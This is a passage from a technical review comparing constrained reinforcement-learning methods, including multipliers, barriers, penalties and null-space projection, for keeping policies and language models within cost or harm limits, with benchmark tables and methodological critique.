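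The connection to the central path is exact only for tabular policies and very small steps. In that case, the policy at training time t maximizes the reward minus 1/t times its distance from the starting policy. The factor 1/t acts as the barrier weight μ and shrinks as training continues, so one run traces a central path without repeated loops. For neural policies, Milosevic and colleagues argue that approaching the limit gradually should also help avoid poor local solutions near it. They illustrate this with a diagram but do not prove it.

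C3PO replaces the barrier distance with a kinked penalty that PPO can use directly:

maximize A_R − κ·max(0, A_C − w·slack)

A_R and A_C are the estimated changes in reward and cost from the update. Because the barrier distance depends only on u, limiting the distance to 0.0013 is the same as limiting u to 5%. The experiments use w = 0.05 and κ = 30. In the running example, a policy at a cost of 0.4 with a limit of 0.5 could raise its cost by 0.005 in one update without a penalty. Even if every update used its full allowance, the slack would take about 14 updates to halve. The rule resembles safe gradient flow, but C3PO enforces it with a penalty instead of a projection. For a policy over the limit, the rule replaces w·slack with the slack itself, which is negative, so the penalty applies until the cost is back at the limit.

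The table gives the final reward of each method, with its final cost in parentheses. All results are averages of five runs, and the cost limit is 25.

| Task | Standard multiplier | PID multiplier | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,210 (28.9) | 3,205 (26.2) | 3,043 (15.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,033 (23.2) | 3,036 (26.5) | 2,458 (13.3) |
| Humanoid | 5,814 (12.7) | 5,877 (20.3) | 5,389 (1.2) |
| Hopper | 240 (38.8) | 1,657 (18.6) | 1,674 (9.9) |
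| CarButton | 0.3 (39.2) | −1.2 (23.8) | 2.3 (53.4) |
| PointGoal | 9.4 (22.5) | 6.1 (21.8) | 23.8 (37.9) |
| RacecarCircle | 30.9 (31.7) | 8.1 (33.3) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| PointPush | 0.6 (18.2) | 1.0 (22.8) | 4.5 (20.2) |

C3PO met the limit on six tasks, compared with four for the standard multiplier and five for the PID version. But it was overcautious on some tasks and unsafe on others. On Humanoid, it used only 1.2 of the 25 allowed and earned 7% less reward than the standard multiplier, which also stayed within the limit. On CarButton and PointGoal, C3PO earned the most reward of the three but far exceeded the limit. The clearest gain is on PointPush, where all three methods met the limit and C3PO earned several times as much reward as the others.

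The low costs are surprising because the method was designed to close the gap to the limit. The large penalty weight may explain them, since a kinked penalty with a high weight can push a policy's cost far below the limit after each small violation. C-TRPO also met the limit on six tasks, and its worst final cost was 34.0, compared with 53.4 for C3PO, so C3PO's simpler update may have made it less safe.

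Milosevic and colleagues show violations during training only as curves. In the examples they plot, the multiplier methods oscillate around the limit, while C3PO stays within it for most of the run. Without totals for all eight tasks, it is hard to tell how typical these examples are.

### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

Belouadah and colleagues do report violations during training. Their own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), is a multiplier method with a correction borrowed from projection. When the policy is over the limit, the weight on the cost becomes

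λ + α·(J_C − d)/‖b‖²

and when it is feasible, only λ remains. The extra term is α times the multiplier that would bring the policy straight back to the limit if the cost were linear. It acts as a quadratic penalty whose strength adapts to the slope of the cost.

The scaling matters because the slope of the cost differs between tasks and stages of training. If the cost is ten times as steep, the same parameter error causes ten times the violation, and the gradient is ten times as large. An ordinary quadratic penalty then pushes the parameters 100 times as hard and may overshoot. Dividing by ‖b‖² keeps the push the same.

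CSPO's average cost over the last 100 of 500 epochs was within the limit on all nine tasks, while the standard multiplier and the PID version each met the limit on five. An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. CSPO's reward was usually competitive. In PointButton, for example, it was 10.2, compared with 9.1 for the standard multiplier, and both methods met the limit. In HalfCheetah, however, CSPO's reward was 2,008, compared with 2,798 for the PID multiplier, which also met the limit.

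To study training itself, the team counted epochs over the limit and measured how long each violation lasted, excluding the first 30% of the run. Averaging the published results over the nine tasks gives:

| Method | Epochs over the limit | Epochs to recover from a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplier | 115 | 12.3 |
| PID multiplier | 126 | 8.5 |
| APPO (multiplier plus ordinary quadratic penalty) | 117 | 4.3 |
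| CSPO | 78 | 4.5 |

Recovery time is a better sign of oscillation than the share of epochs over the limit. Sampling noise alone would make a policy exactly at the limit appear to be over it in about half of all epochs, but those apparent violations would last only about two epochs on average. Violations lasting 12 epochs suggest slow swings. APPO recovers as quickly as CSPO, so the quadratic term probably accounts for the shorter swings, as the theory of damping predicts. CSPO is over the limit in a third fewer epochs than APPO, which may be because of the slope scaling.

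CSPO benefited somewhat from tuning, with α set to 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. A version that set α automatically was about as safe but did not consistently achieve higher reward. The recovery figures cover only methods that use multipliers, so they do not show how often CPO, IPO or C-TRPO exceeded the limit during training. The question matters most for these three methods because their main purpose is to avoid such violations.

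### A trust region with a capped multiplier

Feasible constraint policy optimization (FCPO), which Sun and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, starts from CPO's problem but replaces the cost condition with a kinked penalty of weight σ. Every policy then has an allowed update, so the method needs no separate recovery step. The kink makes the problem awkward to solve directly. The algorithm therefore introduces an extra variable for the slack and alternates between updating the policy, the slack variable and a multiplier. Combining the last two updates gives a simple rule:

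λ ← min(σ, max(0, λ + ρ·(J_C − d)))

This is the ordinary multiplier update with a cap at σ. The policy update adds a quadratic penalty of strength ρ, so FCPO is close to an augmented Lagrangian method inside a trust region. Sun and colleagues compare its behavior to that of a PID controller.

Experiments on eight tasks compared FCPO with several baselines, including a PID multiplier. FCPO met the cost limit of 25 on six tasks, while the PID multiplier met it on three. FCPO also earned more reward than the PID multiplier on all eight. On Humanoid, FCPO earned a reward of 6,620 with a cost of 5.9, and the PID multiplier earned 6,408 with a cost of 36.5. FCPO exceeded the limit on PointGoal and CarGoal, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4.

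These results are less reliable than they look. Each number comes from one trained model evaluated with ten random seeds, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. During evaluation, each policy also always chose its most likely action. On PointCircle this raised FCPO's reward from about 47 to 96, so the tested policy behaved quite differently from the one that training had kept near the limit. Two baselines, CPO and a penalty method called P3O, have results on CarCircle that are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

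The training curves average five runs per method. FCPO's curves are smoother than the others, while the PID multiplier method alternates between meeting and breaking the limit. In a further experiment, varying σ from 5 to 40 changed the results very little, and CarGoal's cost stayed between 29 and 30 at every setting. This makes sense if the required multiplier is below 5, because the cap would then have no effect. It also means that a larger penalty weight cannot fix the two failures.

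### One task in three studies

All three studies include PointGoal with a limit of 25 and 10 million training steps, so their results are roughly comparable. The table again gives reward, with cost in parentheses.

| Study | Standard multiplier | PID multiplier | CPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milosevic and colleagues | 9.4 (22.5) | 6.1 (21.8) | 20.4 (28.2) | C3PO: 23.8 (37.9) |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | CSPO: 23.8 (23.7) |
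| Sun and colleagues | – | 9.4 (28.6) | 20.0 (26.5) | FCPO: 21.3 (29.8) |

The standard multiplier's reward was more than twice as high in one study as in another, at nearly the same cost. C3PO's reward looks like a large improvement over the weaker result, but it is only 9% higher than the stronger one, at a much higher cost. The PID multiplier's reward was 24.7 in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, with a cost of 30.8, but below 10 in the other three studies. CPO was the most consistent, with a reward between 20 and 23 and a cost always slightly over the limit.

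Differences in how the studies measured final performance explain some of this, but they probably don't explain a factor of two. Multipliers are sensitive to their settings, so a badly tuned baseline can make almost any new method look good. CSPO's result on this task is the most convincing of the three because it beat a multiplier that performed well, while staying within the limit.

### Limits on each response leave no room for a barrier

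The language-model methods most similar to these penalize only violations. Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty to the average cost of a batch. Peng and colleagues' rectified policy optimization applies it to each response separately by replacing the cost C with max(C, 0). In the last steps of training with this method, only a few responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with about a third for Safe RLHF, which applies a multiplier to the average cost.

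Peng and colleagues prove that requiring the average of max(C, 0) to be zero is equivalent to their original goal, a safe response every time. But max(C, 0) is never negative, so no policy can be strictly inside this limit. A log barrier cannot be used because it takes the logarithm of the slack, which is never positive. An ordinary multiplier on the same limit would not oscillate, because only positive slack can lower it, but it also could not come back down if it rose too high. A developer who wanted a barrier would have to permit a small average violation, such as 0.1.

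### Protecting general abilities with a projection

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses projection for a different purpose, to keep safety training from making a model worse at mathematics, programming and other ordinary tasks. Its method, NSPO, removes the parts of each safety update that would affect those tasks.

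It works separately on each weight matrix W in the network. The team runs 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and programming tasks through the original model and records the inputs that reach W as the columns of a matrix K. The layer's output on these inputs is WK. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer responds to the recorded inputs exactly as before. The updates with this property form the *null space* of K, and NSPO projects every safety gradient onto it. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so NSPO treats a direction as free if the recorded inputs barely use it.

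The team trained two models that had already been through safety training, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training used GRPO without a KL term, and the safety classifier Llama Guard supplied the reward. Safe RLHF was the multiplier baseline. The first three rows below give the percentage of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response. The other rows give accuracy, except for AlpacaEval, which gives the win rate on general instructions.

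| Benchmark | Llama: start | Llama: Safe RLHF | Llama: NSPO | Qwen: start | Qwen: Safe RLHF | Qwen: NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 41.3 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 32.3 | 0.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 16.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 44.8 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 38.0 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 51.7 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 13.2 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 44.6 | 75.1 |
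| AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 52.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 57.0 | 94.3 |

NSPO made both models much safer with little loss of their other abilities. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative, because Safe RLHF made the models more harmful on most of the safety tests and worse at everything else. Safe RLHF can give up some safety for helpfulness when the starting model is well within the limit on average harm, but the collapse in AlpacaEval scores suggests that the run also went wrong in some other way. Among the other baselines, W-DOOR nearly matched NSPO's HarmBench score on Qwen and did better on SORRY-Bench, but its MATH score fell to 37.

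An ablation gives better evidence for the projection itself. GRPO without a KL term made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the KL term protected those abilities but weakened the safety training, because it pulled the model back toward its less safe starting point. Replacing the KL term with the projection kept most of the safety gains and most of the general abilities. On Llama, the projection added about 5% to the time per training step, while the KL term added 34%.

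NSPO limits the loss of general ability and reduces harm as far as it can within the remaining directions, but it has no cost limit d and does not guarantee any particular level of harm. If the recorded examples included harmful behavior, the projection would protect that too. Protecting more behavior also leaves less room for safety training. Increasing the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000 improved general performance but reduced safety.

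The benchmarks also mostly don't test for overcaution. A model could refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous and still do well on mathematics and programming. Testing NSPO models on such questions would show whether the method reduces harm partly by making them refuse too much.

### Log barriers in language models

A few researchers have applied log barriers to language models. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, cite L3Ms, a 2025 method by Dhillon and colleagues that uses them to build constraints into alignment training. They also derive a smoothed barrier for their own method, MOPO, which trains a model on people's preferences for one goal while keeping its performance on other goals above set levels. With a barrier weight of σ, the objective gains

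σ·log(slack) if the slack is at least σ²

and continues as a straight line with slope 1/σ below that. The largest possible penalty weight is therefore 1/σ, or 10 for σ = 0.1.

Agnihotri and colleagues find the barrier comparable to a multiplier in theory but report that the multiplier did better in their experiments. This is limited evidence against barriers, because MOPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and has a formula for the best policy at each multiplier value, so it avoids much of the lag that makes multipliers oscillate in reinforcement learning. MOPO also constrains how often people would prefer the model's responses, rather than a measured rate of harm.

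A more direct test would train the same language model by reinforcement learning, under the same limit on harm, with each of four methods: Safe RLHF's multiplier, a damped multiplier, a log barrier and C3PO's receding penalty. C3PO would be fairly easy to include because its penalty has the same kinked shape as the one Pandit and colleagues already use. Milosevic and colleagues also suggest language models as a next step. Every run should start from the same feasible model, and each method should get the same computing budget, including tuning, and at least five random seeds.

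The barrier would need larger batches than usual. Suppose the limit is 10% harmful responses and the barrier holds the true rate at 8%. In a batch of 64 responses, the measured rate would be over the limit about a quarter of the time, and the logarithm would then be undefined. Reducing this to about 2% of batches would take roughly 740 responses per update. Averaging over several batches would also reduce the noise, but the delay could bring back the oscillation. The computing budget should therefore count generated responses as well as updates.

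The researchers should publish full training curves for every seed and independent ratings of models saved during training, on both harmful and harmless prompts. They should compare helpfulness between models with similar independently rated harm. Otherwise, a method that stops well short of the limit will look less helpful just because it is more cautious.
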